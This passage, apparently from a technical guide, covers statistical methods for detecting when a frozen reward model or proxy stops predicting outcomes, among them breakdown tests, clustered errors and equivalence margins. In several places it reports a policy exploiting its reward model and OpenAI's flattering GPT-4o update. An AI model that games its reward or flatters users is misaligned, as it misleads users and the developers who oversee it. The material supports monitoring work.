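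The experiment's drift alarm failed. At each refit, it computed the mean absolute difference between the scores and the test results. Before the run, Reddy and Karmakar had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.5 between this number and the calibration gap. The correlation over 15 refits was 0.06.

The choice of statistic may partly explain the weak correlation. If every program scores 0.5, the mean absolute difference between score and outcome is 0.5 whether half of them pass or none do, but the calibration gap is zero in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An alarm based on the absolute difference therefore can't distinguish a policy that exploits its reward model from one whose results are merely uncertain. The test also had only 15 points, so the correlation of 0.06 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.55 and doesn't show that such an alarm is useless.

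### A calibrated judge whose gap stayed flat

The flat gap in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* came from a much stronger proxy, a judge with about 27 billion parameters that estimated the probability that a maths answer was correct. Its developers calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze it and used it to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps. The calibration gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 throughout.

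Its expected calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model but whose scores came from ordinary next-token probabilities. Accuracy on a held-out set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key.

Mean answer length rose from 837 to 1,056 tokens. It also reached 1,049 in the policy trained on the answer key, so the longer answers were probably part of solving harder problems rather than a sign of exploitation. Length is useful for deciding where to look for exploitation, but it can't replace outcome labels.

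The judge did less well in a separate 50-step run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, giving a mean score of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. It still ranked the answers well, with an AUC of 0.89, and accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. The gap is therefore more likely to come from the low base rate of correct answers than from growing exploitation. An analyst can tell these causes apart by checking whether a gap existed at the start of training or widened as the policy changed.

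These results show that a frozen proxy can stay predictive under some optimisation, but we can't infer how much from them because the main run was short, used one random seed and one subject, and paired a large judge with a small policy. The company that built the judge also ran the study.

### Labels that the policy makes for itself

A policy's own answers can also serve as the proxy. In majority-vote training, the policy answers each problem several times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one. This requires no answer key, but the labels change with the policy, so an error that training reinforces can get more votes in the next round.

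Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, compared training on maths problems using true labels, majority-vote labels, and majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. With unfiltered majority-vote labels, performance improved and then dropped sharply. The accuracy of these labels had been falling continually before the drop, so checking a sample against true answers could have given a developer warning. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable, which is good evidence that those labels caused the drop. The pattern held for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

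Wrong labels don't always do such damage. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied the combined update from a batch of problems. If errors on different problems push the policy in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the correct labels push in a common direction and add up. In five models, majority votes and true labels gave updates in the same direction, within measurement error. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

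Randomly flipping 30% of the true labels also preserved the direction of the update, although by Wilson and colleagues' formula it shrinks the expected update to 40% of its size. When they flipped the same share by the same rule on every problem, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost that direction. A learned reward model, which tends to favour the same kind of answer on every problem, also gave a measurably worse direction than true labels did.

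The two findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues compared updates at individual checkpoints, and they too found that training on true labels ended ahead. Small differences can accumulate over a run, especially when it repeats the same problems, and Wang and colleagues went through their problems twice. Anyone checking a proxy needs to know both the share of wrong scores and whether the errors have something in common, such as length, tone or a confident style.

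### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

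OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Offline evaluations looked good, the users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, and the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The reward and the A/B test both depended on what users liked in the moment, so the test was unlikely to reveal an error in the reward. The account is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and several changes shipped together, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

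### What to log at each checkpoint

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of scored answers would not have revealed its decline in Reddy and Karmakar's experiment. The reward model was frozen, so its accuracy on those answers was the same at step 400 as at step 1, even though its calibration gap on the policy's new answers had grown to 0.55. Drawing a larger validation set from the starting policy would hardly help. In the refund example, 37% of random samples of 1,000 answers would contain no refund promise, and a single promise would barely change the AUC.

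The prompts should stay fixed. At every checkpoint, the developer samples new answers to them, scores the answers and obtains true outcomes for a random subset. Using the same prompts prevents a change in difficulty from being mistaken for a change in the proxy's predictive power, provided that the policy doesn't also train on them.

| Quantity, measured on new answers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
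| Mean score, mean outcome and the signed gap between them | Scores that rise without better outcomes |
| Pairwise accuracy among answers to the same prompt | Loss of the ranking that training relies on |
| Mean outcome of the highest-scoring answers | Exploits that are still too rare to affect the averages |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | How far the answers have moved from those used for validation |
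| Length and style of the answers, and their correlation with the proxy's errors | Errors that push every update in the same direction |

The highest-scoring answers need their own outcome labels, because a random subset will contain few of them. The developer should exclude these labels from the overall averages, or give them less weight, because the proxy is most likely to be wrong where its scores are highest.

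A modest number of labels is enough to detect a collapse. With 100 independent labels per checkpoint, the calibration gap typically has a margin of error of about 0.09, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.55 but not a drift of 0.02. Even with 1,000 labels, that drift would be within the margin of error of about 0.03. The developer also needs to save the policy at each checkpoint, because the best version may be hundreds of steps old by the time the gap is clear.

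## Testing for a difference between periods

At the support desk, AUC fell from 0.80 in quarter 1 to 0.74 in quarter 4, and the calibration gap rose from 0 to 0.12. Each figure comes from a sample of 1,000 tickets, so the two quarters would differ somewhat even if nothing had changed. A simple test compares the difference with the sampling error:

z = difference between the quarters / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

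SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates. Without any real change, z falls outside ±1.96 in about 5% of samples.

For AUC, a common formula for the standard error comes from Hanley and McNeil. With A for the AUC, n₁ solved tickets and n₀ unsolved ones, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random solved tickets both outscore one unsolved ticket. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one solved ticket outscores two unsolved ones. The standard error is 0.014 in quarter 1 and 0.016 in quarter 4, so the drop of 0.06 has a z of about 2.9. If there were no real change between the quarters, a difference this large would arise in about 0.4% of samples.

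The calibration gap is the mean of sᵢ − yᵢ, so its standard error is the standard deviation of sᵢ − yᵢ divided by √n. If that standard deviation is 0.42 in both quarters, each standard error is 0.013, and the rise of 0.12 has a z-score of about 6.4.

Both calculations assume that the 2,000 tickets are independent, but they probably aren't, because each customer supplied ten. If tickets from the same customer are similar, the true standard errors would be larger and both z values smaller.

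### The forecast breakdown test

Economists have a more general test for forecasts that arrive in sequence. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as performance significantly worse than a model's record on the data used to fit it. For a frozen reward model, the validation period can take the place of the fitting period. The test then works as follows:

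1. Choose a loss, such as the squared error (sᵢ − yᵢ)².
2. Compute the mean loss over the m validation items.
3. Subtract that mean from the loss of each of the n deployment items. The result is the item's surprise loss.
4. Average the surprise losses.

The null hypothesis is that the average surprise loss has an expected value of zero. The test statistic is

t = √n × average surprise loss / σ̂

A value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which looks only for deterioration. In the simplest case, the variance is

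σ̂² = (1 + n/m) × (c₀ + 2 Σ wⱼcⱼ)

The factor 1 + n/m allows for noise in the validation mean. The bracket is the long-run variance, where c₀ is the variance of the losses and cⱼ is the covariance between losses j places apart in time, with a weight wⱼ that shrinks as j grows. It is needed because bad days often follow one another, so successive losses carry less information than independent ones would.

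A model usually does better on the data it was fitted to than on new data, even when nothing changes. For a linear regression with k coefficients and error variance σ², fitted to m observations, the expected difference in squared error is 2σ²k/m, and Giacomini and Rossi subtract it. A reward model doesn't need this correction if its developers kept the validation tickets out of training. But if the company fitted a 20-parameter calibration map to those 1,000 tickets, the difference would be roughly 4% of the error variance.

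The test result at the support desk depends heavily on the choice of loss. Mean squared error equals the variance of the error plus the square of its mean, so it rose from 0.42² = 0.176 to 0.42² + 0.12² = 0.191. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, t is only 1.3. With the plain error sᵢ − yᵢ as the loss, the same procedure compares the two calibration gaps and gives t = 6.4. Squaring turns a shift of 0.12 into one of 0.014, which is hard to detect against the ordinary variation between solved and unsolved tickets.

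### What the test allows to vary

Giacomini and Rossi allow the distribution of inputs to change over time, as long as the expected loss stays constant. They checked this with simulated data in which inflation always depended on unemployment in the same way, but unemployment followed its actual, uneven path in the United States. A standard test for changes in a model's coefficients wrongly detected a change every time. Their breakdown test produced false alarms at about the intended rate when both periods had at least 100 observations.

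This robustness applies only partly to outcomes that are either 0 or 1, because their variance depends on the probability of success. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts a 0.9 probability of success for easy tickets and 0.3 for hard ones. The mean squared error is then 0.09 for easy tickets and 0.21 for hard ones. If the share of easy tickets falls from 80% in validation to 50% in deployment, the overall error rises from 0.114 to 0.150, and a test with a large enough sample will indicate a breakdown even though the predictions are still correct. Reweighting the deployment tickets to match the validation mix removes this false alarm.

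A significant result therefore doesn't mean that the company should replace its reward model, because outcomes may have become harder for any model to predict. The mean loss can also stay the same when the relation between score and outcome has worsened, if outcomes have become less noisy at the same time. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that changes in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting ability to change.

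Giacomini and Rossi look for causes by regressing the surprise losses on variables known beforehand. The support company could use ticket type, answer length and the number of missing inputs. If long answers had the largest surprise losses, the company could collect more labels for them and be cautious about future changes that make answers longer.

### Why a larger failure can be harder to detect

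Perron and Yamamoto (2018) point out in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* that the breakdown test checks for a single change in mean loss at a known date, the end of the fitting period. It can perform badly when the change comes at another date or there are several changes. Its power, the probability of detecting a real change, can even fall as the change grows.

In one of their simulations, 150 observations had a mean of −b for the first 50, b for the next 50 and −b for the last 50, with random noise of standard deviation 1. They fitted a forecasting model to the first 40 observations and tested its losses for a change at the 5% level. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which each test found a change.

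| Test | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2.5 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown test | 48% | 99% | 38% | 0% |
| Double sup-Wald | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total loss UDmax | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fault lies in the estimate of the long-run variance. During a long bad spell, high losses follow other high losses, so the spell registers as strong dependence and raises σ̂. For example, suppose validation and deployment last 100 days each, and mean daily loss is higher by Δ throughout the second half of deployment. Suppose also that the variance estimate uses covariances between deployment losses up to 50 days apart, with steadily declining weights. For large Δ, the average surprise loss and σ̂ both grow in proportion to Δ, so t settles at about 1.4 and stays below the 1.64 needed for significance, however bad the spell gets. Automatic rules for choosing how many covariances to include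 make this worse, because a large shift leads them to include more.

The remedy is to let the test fit more than one change. The double sup-Wald test tries many end dates for the fitting period and, for each, finds the date when the mean of the later losses changed most. This divides the data into three segments instead of two, so a bad spell can be separated from the good periods before and after it. The total loss UDmax test uses all the losses, from the fitting period and after, and allows up to five changes. It was more powerful than the double sup-Wald test in most of the simulations.

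The second test is simpler for a frozen reward model. Because the model is not re-estimated, its losses don't depend on where the validation period ends, so the analyst can test the whole series of losses once for up to five changes.

Perron and Yamamoto's results on US inflation show how much the choice of test can matter. For one-month-ahead forecasts from a model fitted to data before 1979, the original breakdown test gave a statistic of 0.29, far from significant, while both remedies detected a change at the 1% level. Giacomini and Rossi had found some evidence of a breakdown in the same kind of model, so their test can detect one, but its result depends heavily on where the data are split.

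### Fixed and moving baselines

The choice of baseline also affects power. Suppose the reward model's calibration gap grows by 0.01 every month, from 0 at validation, and the company collects 1,000 labels a month. If it compares each month with the three months before, the difference is always 0.02 and z is about 1.3, so the company could miss the growth for years. If it compares month 12 with a fixed validation set of 3,000 labels, the difference is 0.12 and z is about 7.8.

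Refitting the model has a similar effect. In Perron and Yamamoto's analysis, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome permanently raises the losses of a fixed model. If the model is refitted on a moving window, its losses stay high only until the window fills with data from after the change. This improves forecasts but makes the change harder to detect, so they recommend using a fixed model for the test even when a refitted one would predict better.

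A company can use the refitted reward model in its product and still score the same labelled tickets with the old version. The old version's losses show whether the relation between score and outcome has changed since validation, and the refitted version's losses show whether the product still has a usable proxy.

### Changes at an unknown date

Often nobody knows when a reward model might have become less predictive. The sup-Wald test computes a Wald statistic for a change in mean loss at every permitted date and keeps the largest. With independent losses, the Wald statistic is essentially the square of the z-statistic for the difference in mean loss before and after the date.

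The largest of many statistics will often be high by chance, so searching for the date of a change requires a higher threshold. The 5% critical value is 3.84 for a single change at a known date, but about 8.7 (a z of 2.95) if the search covers the middle 70% of the data. The support desk's z of 2.9 for AUC is convincing if the company chose the two quarters beforehand, but it would be just below the threshold if an analyst had found the split by searching a long series for the biggest difference.

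When the company knows a relevant date, such as the day its judge provider released a new version, it should test for a change on that date because the threshold is lower than in a search. The search can also miss changes near the beginning and end of the sample. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that most such tests in econometrics exclude those dates, and that tests without this restriction usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size. Excluding the last 15% of a year removes the most recent period of nearly eight weeks, when a new failure would matter most.

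These tests work on averages of losses, so they don't apply directly to AUC, which is not such an average. An analyst can instead compute AUC for each week and test whether the mean of the weekly values changed, provided each week has enough solved and unsolved tickets.

### Failures that cancel or pass quickly

A test that compares only two averages can miss a failure. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error is 0.180 in validation. Over the next 2,000 tickets, it is 0.155 for the first 1,000 and 0.205 for the last 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. The average is still 0.180, so the breakdown statistic is zero. But comparing the two halves gives a z of 4.5, and its square, 20, is far above the sup-Wald threshold of 8.7. A company that relied on the breakdown test would keep using the reward model even though its mean squared error had risen by a third between the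 two halves.

Averaging over the whole period can hide a bad half even if the good half is no better than validation. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) gives the example of a forecast that fails from 2007 to 2012 and then recovers. The failure is "averaged-out" over a long evaluation period, although a forecaster who had known about it would have reconsidered the model. Casini's tests therefore compare average surprise losses over short blocks of time and use the largest deviation.

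A brief failure can defeat an average test even if it is enormous. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove this for the usual comparison of two forecasts, which averages the difference between their losses. Suppose the difference is near zero in T − 1 periods and a huge number D in the other one. The mean is then about D/T and the standard deviation about D/√T, so

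t = √T × (D/T) / (D/√T) = 1

The statistic approaches 1 however large D is, and 1 is never significant. The same huge loss can also hide a smaller, lasting difference that the test would otherwise find. Iacone and colleagues compared professional forecasts of US economic growth with a naive forecast, and found the professional forecasts significantly better only when the comparison left out the few pandemic quarters. They advise forecasters to evaluate such periods separately. If the event's date is known, an analyst can check whether its loss is more extreme than, say, 95% of the losses in ordinary periods.

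For temporary failures of moderate length, the standard tool is the fluctuation test from Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*. It also compares two forecasts, but within a moving window of k periods:

F = (sum of the loss differences in the window) / (σ̂√k)

The test uses the largest absolute value of F over all window positions. The support company could use it to check whether its reward model was ever significantly worse than a forecast that gives every ticket the average solve rate. Short windows can detect short failures, but Iacone and colleagues report that windows as short as a tenth of the sample produce too many false alarms. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) proposes applying the sup-Wald and UDmax tests to the loss differences instead.

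The fluctuation test's null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally good throughout, so the analyst has to check the sign of F to see which one did better. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed a one-sided scan test for whether a chosen forecast did better over any interval longer than a set minimum, whenever it starts. They needed it because their inflation forecast, based on individual UK shop prices, beat a simple benchmark only after 2020. Averaging over all years could have led them to discard a forecast that was useful when forecasting was hardest.

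### Tests for a constant correlation

Some companies track the correlation between scores and a graded outcome, such as a customer's rating. Wied, Krämer and Dehling (2012), in *Testing for a Change in Correlation at an Unknown Point in Time*, compare the correlation among the first j items, r_j, with the correlation in the whole sample of T items, r_T:

Q = D × max over j of (j/√T) × |r_j − r_T|

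D scales the result by the sampling variability of the correlation. The factor j/√T keeps correlations computed from only the first few items, which are erratic, from dominating. If the correlation has not changed, Q exceeds 1.36 in about 5% of large samples.

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.6 in the first 500 tickets, 0.4 in the next 500 and 0.5 overall. If scores and ratings are normally distributed and the tickets are independent, D is about 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.33, and Q is at least 1.33 × 15.8 × 0.1 = 2.1. The change is significant even though the analyst never specified a date. The test assumes that the variances of both measures stay constant, but it doesn't require independent data.

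That assumption will often fail for a reward model, since a policy in training may produce answers of increasingly similar quality. *Change Point Analysis of Correlation in Non-stationary Time Series* (2018) develops a test that allows the variance to change. The test guards against false alarms when only the variance has changed, but it doesn't solve the problem of range restriction, which lowers the correlation itself.

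### Change, importance and stability

A significance test is used to test for any change between periods. A company usually needs to know whether the change is large enough to matter, or whether it has enough evidence to call the proxy stable. Both judgments require a margin, the largest change the company is willing to ignore.

The company should choose the margin based on how it uses the score, and do so before looking at the results. If managers use the mean score to report on 20,000 tickets a quarter, a shift of 0.05 in the calibration gap makes their count of solved tickets wrong by 1,000. If that is the largest error they can tolerate, the margin is 0.05 in either direction. The table compares four possible results with this margin.

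| Labels per quarter | Change in calibration gap | 95% interval | Any change shown? | Change above 0.05 shown? | Stability within 0.05 shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.18 | No | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.047 | No | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.009 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the second row, the company found no significant change only because it had few labels. Its data are compatible with both a slight improvement and a shift of 0.18. A non-significant result should not count as proof of stability, because collecting less data makes a real change more likely to go undetected. The same holds for AUC. With 100 labels per quarter, a true fall from 0.80 to 0.74 would be significant only about 15% of the time.

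The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the change is at least as large as the margin, and the company may claim stability only if the test rejects this. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against a rise and one against a fall of 0.05 or more. At the 5% level, both tests reject when the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. The table uses the slightly stricter 95% interval so that the same interval can be used for all three questions.

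A fall in AUC matters more than a rise, so one of the two tests is enough. At the support desk, the 95% interval for the fall is 0.02 to 0.10. The interval excludes zero, so the company has shown that AUC fell. But it contains the 0.05 margin, so the company can't conclude that the fall was large enough to matter or that AUC was stable.

*Change point analysis of second order characteristics in non-stationary time series* (2015) tests whether the correlation between a series and its own earlier values changed by more than a chosen margin at an unknown date. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore indicates a change large enough to matter. With plenty of data, this kind of test is usually more informative than one that rejects for any change, however small.

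Smaller margins require more labels. If the true AUC stays at 0.80 and tickets are independent, the company needs about 940 labels per quarter for an 80% chance of showing that AUC fell by less than 0.05. For a margin of 0.02, it needs about 5,900.

A period's average can also be equivalent to the validation average when the reward model did better in one half of the period and worse in the other. To claim that a reward model was stable throughout six months, the company should require each month to pass its own equivalence test against the validation period. Running six tests doesn't require a stricter significance threshold, because the claim requires all of them to pass. But if a perfectly stable reward model has an 80% chance of passing each month's test, its chance of passing all six could be as low as 26%, so the company would need more labels per month to have a good chance of showing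 that the model was stable.

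## Dependent items and shocks shared by a whole period

The support desk's z values of 2.9 for AUC and 6.4 for the calibration gap are too high if tickets from the same customer are alike, for example because a customer's unusual set-up affects all ten of its tickets. Test prompts written from one template are also dependent, because they share whatever makes the template hard, and so are questions about one document and repeated answers to one prompt. Tickets from different customers can depend on each other too. With a 30-day outcome window, an outage on 20 March can reopen any ticket closed since 18 February, and a price rise can affect every ticket in a quarter.

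Each kind of dependence can make ordinary fluctuations look like drift.

### Ten tickets from each customer

Suppose n tickets come in groups of m, one group per customer. Each ticket's error has variance σ², and any two errors from the same customer have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ², and each ticket has m − 1 partners, each with a covariance of ρσ²:

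variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tickets that would carry the same information.

If ρ is 0.2 at the support desk, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and each quarter's 1,000 tickets count as about 357 independent ones. Standard errors grow by a factor of √2.8 ≈ 1.67. The z for the rise in the calibration gap falls from 6.4 to 3.8, which is still strong evidence. The z for the drop in AUC falls from 2.9 to about 1.7, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

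Adding more tickets from the same customers would help little. Ten tickets from one customer carry about as much information as 3.6 independent tickets, and however many a customer supplies, they never carry more than 1/ρ independent ones would, or five in this case. If the company instead drew one ticket from each of 1,000 customers, it would have 1,000 independent tickets. To show that AUC fell by less than 0.05, it needs about 940 labels per quarter if each comes from a different customer, but about 2,600 if it takes ten from each.

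The formula assumes groups of equal size. With unequal groups, m should be the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, because the average group size can be far too small. Suppose one large customer sends 500 of the 1,000 tickets and 500 others send one each. The average group has two tickets, which would give a design effect of 1.2. The correct figure is about 51, because half of the mean depends on one customer. Limiting the number of labels per customer avoids this, but the result then describes the typical customer more than the typical ticket.

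Dependence can also make a difference between quarters easier to detect. If the company collected labels from the same 100 customers in both quarters, and each customer's peculiarities stayed the same, those peculiarities would cancel out of the difference. The z for the calibration gap would then be 7.1, higher than with independent tickets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise recommends comparing two language models on the same questions.

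### Clustered standard errors

An analyst doesn't need to know ρ in advance. Miller takes the clustered standard error from the social sciences, where it has long been in use. For the calibration gap, the analyst subtracts the mean gap from each ticket's error, adds up these deviations for each customer, and squares each customer's total:

clustered SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over customers (sum of the customer's deviations)²

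If a customer's ten deviations are all 0.1, they sum to 1, and the square of that sum adds 1 to the total. If five are 0.1 and five are −0.1, they cancel and add nothing. The usual formula squares each deviation separately, so it adds 0.1 in both cases.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages. The last column follows from the ratio of the two standard errors.

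| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |

For MGSM, these figures imply a ρ of 0.28, so the 0.2 assumed for the support desk isn't extreme. But the three benchmarks differ so much that a company can't use a ρ estimated from someone else's data.

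Repeated answers to one prompt are a special case of dependent items. Miller shows that the variance of a benchmark's mean score has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, six cut it by 56%, and no number can cut it by more than 67%. Treating each answer as a new question therefore makes the reported standard error too small.

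Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a published case in which the unit of analysis was ambiguous. Anthropic sampled five Claude 2 answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual answers, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate the rate among all 1,640 answers. Kaur recommends that evaluators report ρ or the effective sample size along with the number of answers per prompt.

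She also shows that clustering makes a test more likely to find no failures. If a model produces harmful output for 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing none in 520 independent prompts is 0.5%. If those prompts came from 52 templates, and the ten prompts from each template always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 59%. If a safety monitor misses nothing in such a test, that is much weaker evidence of its reliability than the number of prompts suggests.

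### The cluster bootstrap for AUC

The design effect applies to means, so using it for AUC is a heuristic. AUC is an average over pairs of solved and unsolved tickets. If one customer's tickets all get high scores, the solved ones raise AUC and the unsolved ones lower it, so their effects partly cancel. The true design effect for AUC could therefore be well below the one for the calibration gap. It could also be higher, for example if the reward model ranks some customers' tickets well and others' badly.

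The cluster bootstrap avoids the problem by measuring how much AUC varies when the set of customers changes:

1. Draw 100 customers at random from quarter 1's 100, with replacement, and take all ten tickets each time a customer comes up.
2. Do the same for quarter 4.
3. Compute AUC in each of the two samples and record the difference.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.

The standard deviation of the recorded differences estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate confidence interval. The same procedure works for the calibration slope, Kendall's tau or the mean outcome of the highest-scoring answers. An ordinary bootstrap draws single tickets, so it would split up each customer's tickets and reproduce the error it was meant to fix. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters.

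Which groups to resample depends on how the company collected the data. If it drew 100 customers and then ten tickets from each, it should resample whole customers. If it drew 1,000 tickets at random from thousands of customers, few tickets share a customer, so resampling by customer makes little difference.

### Small samples and few clusters

Clustered standard errors are reliable only in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this with simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. When the questions came in groups, intervals from the clustered formula also contained it less than 95% of the time, and bootstrap intervals were too narrow as well.

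Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. In this model, each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and both the overall rate and the scatter are estimated from the data. The main comparison favours this model, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the model's own assumptions. They report that it generally did no worse than the usual formula when those assumptions were wrong. Their largest benchmark had 100 questions, so the warning applies more to a single week or a rare ticket type than to a quarter with 1,000 labels.

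The number of clusters matters more than the number of items. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) summarises advice from the econometricians Cameron and Miller, who consider about 50 clusters the minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the 5% level raises false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. The support desk's 100 customers per quarter are enough, but a company with 12 business clients would be well below the minimum even if it had 100,000 tickets.

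One remedy is to compute the calibration gap for each client and compare the two sets of gaps with a t-test, which treats the data as 12 observations per quarter. Another is the wild cluster bootstrap. The analyst fits a model in which nothing changed, then randomly chooses for each client whether to flip the signs of all its residuals together, and recomputes the test statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic can get by chance. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) proves that a version of this method keeps false alarms close to the intended rate with a small number of large clusters, under certain conditions. The proof covers instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects, so it doesn't automatically extend to AUC.

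### A shock to the whole quarter

Resampling customers can't account for an event that affects all of them. If an outage sends every customer back to support in one quarter, every resample of that quarter includes the outage.

Suppose that each quarter's true calibration gap differs from the long-run average by a random amount with standard deviation τ. Individual errors have a standard deviation of σ around the quarter's own value. Averaged over T quarters with n independent tickets each,

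variance of the mean = τ²/T + σ²/(Tn)

More tickets per quarter reduce only the second term. With τ = 0.05, σ = 0.42 and 1,000 tickets in each of four quarters, the standard error is 0.026. Raising the number of tickets to 100,000 per quarter lowers it only to 0.025, while using eight quarters of 1,000 tickets lowers it to 0.018.

A comparison of two quarters contains two such shocks. Allowing for both the shocks and the similar tickets from each customer, the standard error of the change is

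√[2 × (0.05² + 2.8 × 0.42²/1,000)] = 0.077

The rise of 0.12 then has a z of about 1.55, which is not significant. Even with unlimited tickets, z could not exceed 1.70.

| What the standard error allows for | z for the calibration gap |
|---|---|
| 2,000 independent tickets | 6.4 |
| Similar tickets from the same customer | 3.8 |
| Similar tickets and ordinary movement between quarters | 1.55 |

The last two rows test different null hypotheses, so they do not contradict each other. A z of 3.8 is strong evidence that the gap was larger in quarter 4 than in quarter 1. A z of 1.55 means that a rise of this size is not unusual for ordinary quarters. The first result matters to managers who report the number of solved tickets, because with 20,000 tickets in quarter 4, their count would be about 2,400 too high, whatever the cause. The second result matters more for deciding whether to replace the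 reward model, since an ordinary shock may pass on its own.

τ is hard to estimate because each past quarter supplies only one observation. If four quarters have a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.03 to 0.19, even without sampling error within each quarter. With 20 quarters, it runs from about 0.04 to 0.07. Any past quarter in which the reward model really had deteriorated would also inflate the estimate of τ and make the next deterioration harder to detect.

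A long record also provides a better baseline than a single quarter. Suppose that the gap averaged zero over the K quarters before quarter 4, with an observed standard deviation of 0.055 including sampling error. The statistic for quarter 4 is

t = 0.12 / [0.055 × √(1 + 1/K)]

With eight earlier quarters, t is 2.06, below the threshold of 2.36 for so few observations, and with 20 it is 2.13, just above the threshold of 2.09. But 20 quarters is five years, and hardly any company will have kept the same reward model and the same definition of a solved ticket for that long.

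### Correlated loan defaults

Banks have had the same problem for decades. They assign each borrower a probability of default, and a year later they compare the forecast with the share of borrowers who defaulted. A binomial test is not enough for this comparison because it assumes that defaults are independent, and a recession makes many borrowers default together.

The standard model gives each borrower i an asset value

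Rᵢ = √r × X + √(1 − r) × εᵢ

X is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, εᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and r is the asset correlation. X and εᵢ are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The borrower defaults if Rᵢ falls below a threshold. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) used this model to calculate how many defaults should lead a bank to reject a forecast default rate of 1%, with a target false alarm rate of 1%.

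| Borrowers | Independent defaults | Asset correlation 5% | Asset correlation 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) | 35 (3.5%) | 77 (7.7%) |
| 10,000 | 125 (1.3%) | 322 (3.2%) | 755 (7.6%) |

Having ten times as many borrowers brings the critical rate much closer to the forecast when defaults are independent, but makes hardly any difference when they are correlated. A bank that ignored an asset correlation of 5% and rejected forecasts at 19 defaults would reject roughly 10% of correct forecasts instead of 1%.

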